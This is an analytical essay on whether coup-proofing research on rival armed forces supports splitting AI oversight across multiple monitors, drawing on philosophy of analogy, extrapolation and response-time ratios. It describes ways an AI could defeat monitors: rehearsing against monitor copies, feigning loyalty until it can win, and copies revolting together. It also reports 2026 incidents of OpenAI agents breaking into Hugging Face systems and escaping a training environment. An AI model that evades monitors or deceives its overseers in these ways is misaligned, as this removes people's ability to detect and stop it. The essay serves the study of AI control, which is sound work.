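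A ruler's risk of being overthrown in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses Powell and Thyne's data, countries have faced a coup attempt in about 4% of years since 1950. At that rate and the success rates above, a ruler without many counterweights has about a 2% chance of being overthrown each year, and a ruler with many has about a 1.1% chance. But if founding a new guard pushed the chance of an attempt above about 7% for a year, the ruler would be in more danger that year than before. The protection could still be worth having for someone who expects to rule for decades and can survive the early period.

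The kind of force may matter too. De Bruin found more coup attempts after new militias and intelligence services, but no statistically significant increase after new presidential guards or militarised police. Three of four case studies fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived, while Mali built up a popular militia and its president fell in 1968. The exception is Ghana, where Kwame Nkrumah expanded a presidential guard and the army overthrew him in 1966. Because there were so few new forces of each type, the lack of a significant increase after new guards is only weak evidence that guards are harmless.

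The third outcome is civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to one, but De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. The added risk is nearly unavoidable, since the counterweight works by making soldiers fight each other. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup that became a civil war in 1965.

War can also develop more slowly. Powell (2017) argues that rulers who fear a coup are reluctant to send their protective forces away from the capital, which makes it harder to deal with a rebellion in the provinces. Powell therefore expects the effect of coup-proofing on civil conflict to depend on how serious the coup threat is. A ruler with the same two armies who didn't fear a coup could send both against the rebels.

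### What other studies found

Powell cites several studies, including De Bruin's, as evidence that coup-proofing can reduce the likelihood of coups. Their agreement is encouraging, but "coup-proofing" is a broader term than counterbalancing. Quinlivan also uses it to cover putting relatives in key posts, training the army well and funding all these measures. If a ruler uses them all at once and survives, nobody can tell how much counterbalancing contributed. Ülgül and Demir conclude from Turkey's history that a country with an army as politically active as Turkey's will struggle to restrain its officers unless it combines several of these methods.

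*The Myth of Coup-proofing* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, it argues that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time in power, but that the general risk of a coup remains high however long they rule.

The disagreement may be smaller than the title suggests, because the risk per year and the risk over a whole reign are different quantities. A ruler who faces a 2% risk of a coup each year for 13 years has about a 23% chance of falling to one, and so does a ruler who faces a 1% risk for 26 years. The second ruler's defences have halved the yearly risk, but a study that compares whole reigns would find no improvement. It would be a mistake to conclude from either result that coup-proofing works or fails without stating the period.

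### Frightened rulers build guards

Rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to build a second army, and they are often right to be afraid. Coup attempts increase after a new force appears, but De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't show whether the force provokes officers or rulers build it because they already expect trouble.

This could even hide a strong deterrent effect. Suppose insecure rulers face an 8% yearly chance of a coup attempt and secure ones face 2%. Only the insecure rulers counterbalance, and doing so halves their risk to 4%. A researcher comparing the two groups would find coup attempts twice as common among rulers with rival forces, even though the forces made those rulers safer.

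For coup success, the bias could run in either direction. If counterbalancing rulers face unusually determined armies, the figures understate how well their forces work. But perhaps only rulers who are already strong can safely create a rival to the army, in which case some of the apparent effect of the forces comes from the rulers' existing strength. De Bruin checked one version of this worry, that military strength explains the results, and found only weak correlations between the army's strength and either counterbalancing or coup success.

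Timing can create the same problem. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) addresses the puzzle of how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, and examines how failed coups affect this counterbalancing. A failed coup gives the ruler an excuse to purge the officers who were most likely to try again. If the ruler creates a guard at the same time, later plots may fail because the most capable plotters are in prison, which would make the guard look more effective than it is.

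Regime type could also confound the findings, since both the number of counterweights and the way autocracies end vary with the type of autocracy. The finding on coup success is probably more trustworthy than the finding on attempts. The case studies show soldiers resisting coups, which directly supports the finding on success, but no comparable evidence shows that plotters acted because they resented a new force rather than because of some older grievance.

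### The finding in one sentence

De Bruin limits the book to traditional military coups, and to countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. It doesn't cover presidents who seize extra powers for themselves, or crowds that storm a parliament. With those limits, and the conditions that the mechanism suggests, the historical half of the argument for split oversight comes to this:

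Between 1960 and 2010, some rulers in states with weak norms against coups had a second armed force close to the seat of power, under separate command, whose members expected to be worse off under a new ruler. Once a military coup had begun, it was probably less likely to succeed against these rulers than against rulers without such a force.

The last condition has the weakest support, because it comes from tracing a small number of coups, and De Bruin's statistics measure how forces were organised, not what their members expected. Without it, the sentence would be easier to apply but would also cover forces that had nothing to lose from a coup and little reason to resist one.

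The claim that rulers who kept rival armed forces were harder to overthrow is true if it means that a given coup attempt was more likely to fail. Many readers will take it to mean that such rulers were overthrown less often, though the evidence for that is weaker, or that their regimes were more stable, which the findings on civil war count against.

### Precedents matched to kinds of AI

Writers on AI policy can state conditions like these too. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, looks at how governments and researchers governed four earlier technologies. Vermeer proposes a different precedent for each of several ways AI could develop, instead of asking which technology AI resembles overall.

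| Precedent | What happened | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States controlled fissile material, tests and delivery systems by treaty | Very dangerous, expensive to develop, and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored |
| The internet | Governments paid for early research, then left standards to open private bodies | Low risk |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers paused risky experiments until they agreed on safety rules | Dangerous but open to many developers |
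| Encryption | The United States restricted exports, but determined users abroad still got the software | Dangerous but open to many developers; mainly a warning |

The nuclear row shows why the conditions matter. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Supporters of an international agency for AI often point to that record. Vermeer attributes much of it to controls on things inspectors can find and count, since secrecy failed when knowledge leaked or other countries rediscovered it. If people can eventually build dangerous AI models on ordinary computers, inspectors may have nothing equivalent to count, and the precedent would no longer support the case for an agency.

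Genetic engineering allows something closer to a controlled comparison, because the same field tried a pause more than once. In the 1970s, scientists worldwide observed a voluntary moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming. After 2013, a more precise editing tool made it practical to make heritable changes to human embryos. Scientists again called for a halt, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Leading scientists disagreed about whether a formal moratorium would help.

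Vermeer's explanation is that the earlier debate involved a small community and a narrow question of laboratory safety, while the later one involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that nobody could settle. This suggests a condition for a pause on AI research, which is that the people who would have to stop agree on what the danger is. Someone proposing a pause can check this in advance.

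The evidence behind these conditions is thinner than De Bruin's. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. That is a reasonable way to examine a current debate, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of how societies govern technology. Each condition also rests on only one or two histories. Nuclear weapons are costly, frightening and dependent on rare materials, so the nuclear case alone can't show which of these features made control possible, or whether an AI system with only two of them could be controlled.

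## What it takes to carry a finding from regimes to AI

Even if De Bruin is right that counterbalancing made coups less likely to succeed, anyone who uses this finding to argue that developers should split AI oversight is arguing by analogy. They first have to choose who in the AI case corresponds to whom in the history, and people often make this choice without noticing.

### Is AI the army or the ruler?

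The argument for split oversight compares people to a ruler and AI systems to soldiers who might turn on that ruler. Rulers divided their soldiers between separate commanders and kept control of their pay and weapons. In this version of the comparison, a developer would keep AI systems apart and make them rely on people for computing power and permission to act.

But AI could also be the ruler in the comparison. If AI systems set budgets, choose whom to hire and direct police patrols, people are the subjects, and the relevant history is about how subjects restrained governments. They used constitutions, courts, fixed terms of office and newspapers that could print what officials had done. That history suggests limiting the AI systems' power and making their actions public.

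Counterbalancing protects whoever is in charge, so its value for AI oversight depends heavily on who that is. Rival forces help people stay in charge if they already are. But if an AI system is in charge, the people who want to shut it down are in the plotters' position, and rival monitors that answer to the AI system make their job harder. In that case, the same finding about coups counts against the design.

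An experiment from 1991 shows how easily people settle on different versions of one analogy. In the two days after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other people and countries to their counterparts in the Second World War. Only 42 gave answers complete and conventional enough for the main analysis. Of these, 21 matched the United States to itself and President Bush to Roosevelt, while 13 matched the United States to Britain and Bush to Churchill. Only 8 mixed the two versions.

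How students matched the United States also affected their other matches. Of the 16 students who matched the United States to itself and gave an answer for Saudi Arabia, 8 matched Saudi Arabia to Britain. None of the 7 who had already used Britain for the United States did so. Spellman and Holyoak compare the result to the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two ways of looking solid. Both sets of matches are coherent, so coherence can't show which one to use. They might also suggest different policies, since Churchill opposed Hitler early, whereas the United States under Roosevelt entered the war only after Japan had bombed it.

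A follow-up, *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1996), tested the theory that people's purposes help determine the matches they make between two cases. It used analogies whose structure leaves some of the matches open. If the theory is right, someone who already favours split oversight will probably find it natural to think of AI as an army.

A better way to choose is to ask who can currently stop whom. A coding agent that an engineer can switch off fits the army version. A system whose decisions nobody reviews, and which nobody could switch off without closing a hospital, is closer to a ruler. The same system could move from the first position to the second without any software change, just because people stopped checking its work. Anyone arguing from history should therefore state which version they are using and what would make it out of date.

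### Why counting similarities fails

Once the roles are fixed, adding similarities does not necessarily strengthen the analogy, even if armies and AI systems both have specialised parts, follow orders and can do great damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

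A closer match between two cases can even weaken the inference from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is cold, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Today's Mars is therefore the closer match, but ancient Mars was more likely to support life, because cold makes life difficult.

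In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table, with the source on one side and the target on the other. She used terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is what the two are known to share, the negative analogy is how they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is what people know about the source but not yet about the target. The small table below does this for split oversight.

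| Part of the analogy | Rival forces and AI monitors |
|---|---|
| Positive | Rulers and developers both rely on watchers who might fail them |
| Negative | Two guards are different people, while two monitors can be copies of one model |
| Neutral | Guards resisted coups because they expected to lose from them; monitors may or may not have a comparable reason |

An advocate wants to conclude that a second watcher makes a takeover less likely to succeed, but this conclusion is also in the neutral part of the analogy. Hesse allowed such a conclusion only if the two sides share observable features, those features are causally connected to the conclusion in the source, and no known difference between the sides removes anything essential. For instance, physicists once treated heat as a fluid, and the analogy was very productive. On Hesse's view, it became unacceptable when experiments showed that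 heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids behave.

These conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed rods attracted electricity, so he thought they might attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve features to attraction to pointed rods. He ended by proposing a test, "Let the experiment be made", which is about as much as an analogy without a known causal link can justify.

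### What the mechanism uses

The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two requirements. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the source. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so the source and target must not differ in anything the connection depends on.

Bartha's method is easiest to see in mathematics. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Someone judging this guess can ignore most differences between boxes and rectangles. They should go through the proof about rectangles, note everything it uses, and check whether any of that is missing in three dimensions.

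In the argument for split oversight, De Bruin's traced coups take the place of the proof. The mechanism they point to, soldiers resisting because they stood to lose, uses at least four things:

- The second force decides for itself whether to join.
- It has a stake in the ruler's survival.
- It doesn't believe the plotters' promises.
- It can act before the coup is over.

A developer can probably supply the last of these, since a monitor can read a proposed action before it takes effect. The stake is harder to supply. A monitor might be indifferent to who wins, in which case its behavior can't be predicted from what an officer would gain or lose under each government. Developers could instead train the monitor to report problems whatever the consequences for itself. That might work better than self-interest, but it would be a different mechanism, and the record of palace guards provides very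 little evidence about its reliability.

An analogy that meets both requirements may still support only a weak conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling an idea plausible can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. Many good analogies establish only that an idea deserves investigation.

### Facts instead of rules

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton doubts that any general set of rules can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that each new rule leaves some cases to intuition, so philosophers add more rules, which leave other cases to intuition. In his view, a particular fact that holds for both cases justifies an analogy, and people have to find that fact by investigating the world.

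Galileo's work on the moon is one of Norton's main examples. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright part, as mountain peaks on earth seem to do at sunrise. He concluded that the moon had mountains and calculated that the tallest were about four miles high. This conclusion was justified because the moving dark patches on the moon were shadows, formed by straight rays of sunlight as on earth. The earth was just a convenient example. Norton points out that Galileo could have used a person whose nose catches the light first as they turn their head towards a lantern.

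The moon's depressions also look like seas, but they contain no water. The earth and the moon were just as similar overall when people wrongly inferred that the moon had seas as when Galileo correctly inferred that it had mountains. But only the inference about mountains was supported by a fact about both bodies.

Engineers treat some analogies this way. According to the Reynolds analogy, a fluid moving through a pipe loses momentum and heat by the same process. If so, a number that measures friction, divided by eight, should equal a number that measures heat transfer. Engineers could then estimate heat transfer from friction, which is much easier to measure. They tested the analogy with measurements and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

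Bartha (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Norton's approach gives no usable guidance when the fact linking the two sides of an analogy is unclear, or is what the argument is meant to establish. The objection is fair, and it applies to most analogies between regimes and AI. Bartha does agree with Norton that there is no universal formal scheme for reasoning by analogy.

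A finding about split oversight might carry over from regimes to AI if, in both, whatever defeats one watcher usually fails to defeat the other. This may have been true of many palace guards, but finding out whether it is true of two AI monitors requires testing those monitors. Once someone had done that, evidence about the guards would add little.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate from a source because they can't learn enough by studying the target directly. But to trust the extrapolation, they need to know that the source and target are alike in the ways that matter. If they know that much about the target, they may already have the answer without the source.

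One way to avoid the circle is to assume that the source and target are alike until someone finds a difference. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, notes that this would, oddly, make extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least. An argument about AI systems that nobody has built yet would be very easy to justify by this standard, because nobody has had the chance to find the differences.

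Steel's own answer is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. The main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Feeding people aflatoxin in a trial would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

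Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The early steps were similar in all three, but in the later steps mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and the researchers reached this conclusion without following the whole path from poison to cancer in humans.

Steel adds that some stages are more informative than others. If every effect of the poison must pass through one late stage, researchers can check that stage alone. If exposure changes that stage in humans as it does in rats, any earlier differences between the species were too small to block the effect.

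A second palace guard might stop a coup in four steps: plotters win over or defeat the first force, the second force finds out, it decides to resist, and its resistance succeeds. AI monitors seem most likely to differ from guards at the decision to resist, and the whole effect depends on that step. Following Steel's advice, a developer should therefore check whether a second monitor still raises the alarm after the first has failed or changed sides.

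This is good advice, but it is nearly circular. A developer who had measured how often the second monitor raises the alarm in that situation would already know most of what they wanted to know about split oversight. History would have shown which stage to test, but the test would supply nearly all the evidence. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the researchers escaped the circle even in the aflatoxin case.

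Khosrowi identifies another problem, which is more serious for AI. Researchers studying aflatoxin were explaining cancers that had already developed in people who had been exposed to it. But policymakers usually want to predict what a new measure will do in a place that has never tried it. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country. People in another country might use them as fishing nets. If nobody there has ever received a net, existing statistics can't show what people would do with one.

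Claims about how to oversee future AI systems are predictions of this kind. Khosrowi suggests two partial remedies. Researchers can test one piece of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. They can also ask people what they would do with a net. Developers can do something similar to the first by running experiments on today's AI agents, although later systems may behave differently. Asking AI systems what they would do looks much weaker. People already misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, and a monitor that intended to help another system escape would have an obvious reason to deny it.

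*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes Steel's method as similar in spirit to older accounts of analogy, though better worked out. The paper also suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing mechanisms. That possibility is hard to rely on here, because nobody has a record of successful extrapolations from armies to software.

### Adjusting for a different mix

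Sometimes people know how the source and target differ and can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a treatment that researchers test in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

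P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. do(x) means that somebody deliberately applies the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of observing who happens to get it. The asterisk marks the target, New York, and Σ_z means summing over all age groups.

The same calculation applies to watchers, such as guards or AI monitors. Suppose that each watcher misses 20% of the faults it ought to catch. Here x is adding a second watcher, y is a fault getting past both, and z is whether the pair is independent or overlapping. Of the faults that the first watcher misses, the second also misses 20% if the pair is independent and 90% if it is overlapping.

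| Kind of pair | Faults that both miss | Benefit of the second watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% | 16 percentage points |
| Overlapping | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% | 2 percentage points |

Now suppose that 90% of pairs in the historical source were independent, because the two forces were made up of different people under different commanders. Adding a second watcher there left this share of faults uncaught:

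0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.054

Misses fell from 20% to 5.4%, a benefit of 14.6 points. If only 10% of AI pairs are independent, the weights swap:

0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.166

Misses fall only from 20% to 16.6%, a benefit of 3.4 percentage points. A developer who used the historical figure unadjusted would expect more than four times the real benefit. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the mistake, because each misses 20% of faults whichever kind of pair it belongs to.

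### When the adjustment goes wrong

The formula requires the effect within each kind of pair to be the same in the source and the target. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is only a proxy for what matters. Suppose the researchers had recorded people's language skill instead of their age. New Yorkers with a given skill level might differ in age from Los Angeles residents with the same level, and so respond differently to the treatment.

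The label "under separate command" could mislead people about AI in the same way. Suppose 90% of separately commanded forces were independent, but only 30% of monitors from separate companies are. Such a gap is a real worry because there is evidence that AI models share errors. If an independent second watcher is worth 16 points and a non-independent one is worth 2, then a second watcher under separate command was worth 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 2 = 14.6 points in the source, while a second monitor from a separate company is worth 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 2 = 6.2. Weighting by the share of monitors that come from separate companies would miss this difference, because monitors from separate companies are less likely to be independent than separately commanded forces were.

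Adding the second monitor can also change the mix. A developer might train both monitors on the same record of past faults, so that pairs that began as independent come to overlap. The right weights are those that hold after the second monitor is added. Trott retells an example from Steel that shows how far such changes can go. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, and everyone did better at first. But landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their neighbours. Poorer villagers lost wages, along with the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to secure their labour. A correct account of the village economy before the project would have given the wrong prediction, because the project changed how the economy worked.

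The historical data also pose a problem. The formula is designed for effects measured in an experiment, but rulers chose whether to counterbalance rather than being assigned to do so at random. Any bias this left in De Bruin's figures carries over into the estimate for AI.

### A condition that no regime had

The most serious failure occurs when the target includes a kind of case that the source never had, because the formula then requires an effect that nobody has observed. For example, an AI system might have exact copies of both monitors and be able to rehearse against them thousands of times before acting, whereas people plotting against a regime have never had copies of its guards to practise on.

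Suppose half of AI pairs are in this position, 5% are independent, and 45% overlap. The two familiar kinds contribute 0.05 × 16 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.7 points, and the new kind contributes half of its unknown benefit. If the second monitor can only add alarms, that benefit is between 0 and 20 points, so the total is between 1.7 and 11.7. If the second monitor can also cancel the first one's alarms, it could turn every catch into a miss, which would bring the total down to −38.3.

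More historical evidence won't narrow that range. A developer could assume the new kind behaves like an overlapping pair, which would give a total of 2.7 points, but that assumption needs evidence from AI. In the extreme case Pearl and Bareinboim describe, there is no reason to think the two sides share any mechanism, so nothing carries over and researchers have to work out the effect from the target alone.

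Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers prefer to list threats to a generalisation, which looks prudent, rather than state the assumptions that would justify it, which invites criticism. In the argument about AI and history, a critic who says that AI differs from armies in countless ways has listed threats, while an advocate who cites the palace guard has usually made assumptions without stating them. It would be more useful for the advocate to write, "This holds if a second monitor catches most of what the first one misses", because others could then check that assumption.

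### How far history can move a belief about AI

A historical finding might make a claim about AI more believable even without an estimate of the effect, but basic probability theory limits how much.

Let H be the historical finding, for instance that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. Let A be the claim about AI, that splitting oversight makes a takeover less likely to succeed. Let *t* be the probability that A is true if H is true, and *b* the probability that A is true if H is false. Then

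P(A) = *t* × P(H) + *b* × (1 − P(H)) = *b* + (*t* − *b*) × P(H)

Suppose new evidence about the past changes P(H) but leaves *t* and *b* alone. The first *b* is the same before and after, so it cancels, which leaves

change in P(A) = (*t* − *b*) × change in P(H)

Suppose a historian finds a plotter's letter that raises belief in H from 50% to 91%. If *t* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, belief in the AI claim rises from 35% to 39.1%, or about 4 points. If the historian proved H with certainty, the total gain would still be only 5 points.

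*b* is well above zero because split oversight could work for reasons unrelated to coups. For example, two checks might catch more ordinary software errors than one. The gap between *t* and *b* measures how much the truth about regimes matters to the truth about AI, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Someone who thought *t* was 0.7 would gain 16.4 points from the same letter, but showing that *t* is that high would require an argument about AI systems.

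Longer chains of reasoning make the gap smaller. The finding about coups may support a general principle about rival watchers, which in turn supports the claim about AI. If the gap is 0.5 at the first link and 0.2 at the second, the gap for the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the figure in the example. Roche and Shogenji prove a more general version of this in *Dwindling Confirmation*. When evidence affects each claim only through the one before it, and no claim logically guarantees the one before or after it, support weakens at every link on all thirteen of the main measures that philosophers have proposed.

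If evidence also bears on the final claim other than through the intermediate claims, its support for the final claim can disappear or reverse. Roche and Shogenji's *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives an example. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have a doctorate, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid.

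Evidence about mechanisms can strengthen the case for counterbalancing in regimes while weakening the case for split oversight of AI. Suppose that tracing more coups raises belief in H from 50% to 80%, but also shows that guards resisted almost entirely because they feared for their own positions. AI monitors may have no such fear, so *t* falls from 0.4 to 0.32 while *b* stays at 0.3. Belief in the AI claim then falls from 35% to 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 31.6%.

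The choice of roles can also change the sign of the gap. If AI is the ruler, evidence that counterbalancing works is evidence that rival monitors would protect the AI system from people, so *t* might be 0.3 and *b* 0.4. Someone who thinks the two versions are equally likely to apply then has an average of 0.35 for both *t* and *b*, so the plotter's letter does not change their belief about AI.

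## How speed and substrate change the comparison

An AI agent can copy a database in the time a colonel takes to find the car keys, and people often cite this speed as the reason that nothing about coups applies to AI. But a palace guard never had to be fast by any absolute standard. It only had to be faster than the plotters. What has to match between a regime and an AI system is therefore a ratio:

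response ratio = time the overseer needs to notice and act ÷ time the failure needs to complete

An overseer can step in before a failure is complete only if the ratio of its response time to the failure's duration is below 1. A two-day coup that the ruler's forces meet within a day has a ratio of 0.5. A ten-minute AI failure that someone notices after a day has a ratio of 144. But a monitor that stops a two-minute failure within one minute has the same ratio as the coup, although everything happens 1,440 times faster.

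An overseer can lower the ratio by responding faster or by making the action take longer. Diem's palace guard mostly did the second in 1960, keeping the attackers out until loyal divisions reached Saigon. A developer does something similar by making an agent wait for approval before it moves money or deletes records.

A ratio based on average times can look safe even when the overseer is too slow for many failures. Suppose an overseer always needs 15 minutes to act, and half of all failures take 5 minutes while the other half take an hour. The average failure takes 32.5 minutes, so the ratio of response time to failure time is 0.46, but half of the failures are over before the overseer acts. The developer therefore needs a separate ratio for each kind of failure.

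### The collapses of 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power at very different speeds. The Los Angeles Times (December 1989) reported a comment then circulating in the region that the change took ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia, and would take ten hours or ten minutes in Romania. The Nation's Memory Institute's *Annus Mirabilis* credits the first four figures to the historian Timothy Garton Ash. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled the capital that month, about a week after the first protests.

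Suppose that a ruling party needed 30 days to notice that it was losing its grip, agree on a response and carry it out.

| Country | Length of the collapse, according to the saying | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10 years | 0.008 |
| Hungary | 10 months | 0.1 |
| East Germany | 10 weeks | 0.43 |
| Czechoslovakia | 10 days | 3 |

By these figures, only the Czechoslovak party was too slow, yet all four lost power. Poland's government imposed martial law in 1981 and then had most of a decade to try something else. A low ratio gives an overseer time to act, but the action can still fail, or the overseer may decide not to fight.

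The saying is also a joke with round numbers, and its time spans start from different kinds of events. Counting Czechoslovakia's from Charter 77, a dissident petition of January 1977, gives nearly 13 years and a ratio well below 0.01. Anyone who calculates a ratio for AI also has to choose a starting event, and should say which one they chose.

These collapses are useful evidence about warning but not about rival forces, because none of them was a military coup. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then collapse after a small event makes the opposition seem slightly larger.

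An invented example with two towns of ten people shows how small a difference can change the outcome of a protest. Each person will protest once a certain number of others are already protesting. In the first town those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so one person protests and nobody joins. The second town is the same except that the second person needs only 1 other protester. That person joins, which brings in the third, and so on until all ten are protesting. The two towns would have looked identical to the police the day before the protest.

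Kuran's later article, *Now out of Never*, applies this to the 1989 revolution in Eastern Europe, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. East Europeans had hidden their views so well that they misled even themselves. Some leaders also weren't paying attention. According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall came down.

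Scholars still disagree about why it happened. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern argued that East Germans took to the streets because they overestimated their chances. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann thinks their survey data were inadequate and that better theories were available. The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the communist establishment was mostly responsible for bringing down its own system everywhere except Poland. Kuran's account suggests that a warning might have been found in private opinions the police could not see, while Kotkin's suggests it might have been found inside the ruling party.

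Kuran's problem also applies to AI. A system that would act against its overseers only when it expected to win would behave just like a loyal one until then. Copies of one model might also all have the same threshold for joining a revolt. If ten copies would each join once three others had, one or two faulty copies would change nothing, but a third would bring in the remaining seven at once. Such a group is more stable than the second town, but gives less warning if it does revolt.

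### How fast can the overseers of AI act?

OpenAI had two incidents in 2026 with dates or times that can be used to calculate the ratio. In July, its agents coordinated with one another for days and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main activity ran from 8 to 13 July and that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

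The response took 12 days and the failure about 5, a ratio of 2.4. The failure was slower than most coups, so its speed can't explain why OpenAI missed it. OpenAI points out that an agent's actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks. Regimes match AI systems most closely in time when failures are this slow, and here the overseer did worse than a ruler who takes a day to respond to a two-day coup, a ratio of 0.5.

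In September an agent got online from a training environment that should have been closed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, or about 162 minutes after first contact. The ratio of this response time to the time a failure needed would have been 0.11 for a failure that needed a day and 16 for one that needed ten minutes.

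OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. They include a central stopping system which, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. That limit excludes the time taken to notice a problem. If somebody had used such a system in September at the moment they acknowledged the alert, the response would have taken just under 16 minutes instead of 162. The ratio for a ten-minute failure would still have been about 1.6, and cutting the 35 seconds to zero would barely change it, because noticing took 15 of those minutes.

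OpenAI designed the system to stop model output if the system itself goes down, a safeguard rulers did not have. Coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, but an AI agent that disabled this system would stop its own output. It would have to take over the system and keep it running, which is presumably harder.

Overseers can also use fast AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if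 they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

At their limits, those two periods plus the halt come to about 61 minutes, or a ratio of about 6 for a ten-minute failure. Most of the delay is investigation and human judgement. Removing the humans would lower the ratio, but false alarms would then stop harmless jobs. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs a day and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. Automatic stops would kill 100 harmless jobs every day, while checking each for half an hour would take 50 hours of staff time. A fast overseer therefore needs a detector with very few false alarms, or stops that cause so little disruption that nobody minds them.

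Speed also changes the value of split oversight, and the effect depends on who may stop the agent. Suppose a failure takes 10 minutes, and each of two monitors is independently equally likely to notice the problem after 5 minutes or after 20.

| Who can stop the agent | Chance of stopping it in time |
|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 50% |
| Either of two monitors | 75% |
| Two monitors who must agree | 25% |

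If a developer copied the idea of rival powers by requiring both monitors to agree on a stop, fast failures would become more dangerous. Palace guards belong in the middle row, since they could resist without the army's permission. If the two monitors always notice at the same moment, as copies might, the chance is 50% in every row.

### What keeps subordinates loyal or divided

The two sides also differ in substrate, or what the subordinates are made of. Soldiers are people, whereas an AI model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights don't age, and anyone who has them can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows. Developers can also retrain a model and partly read its internal activity.

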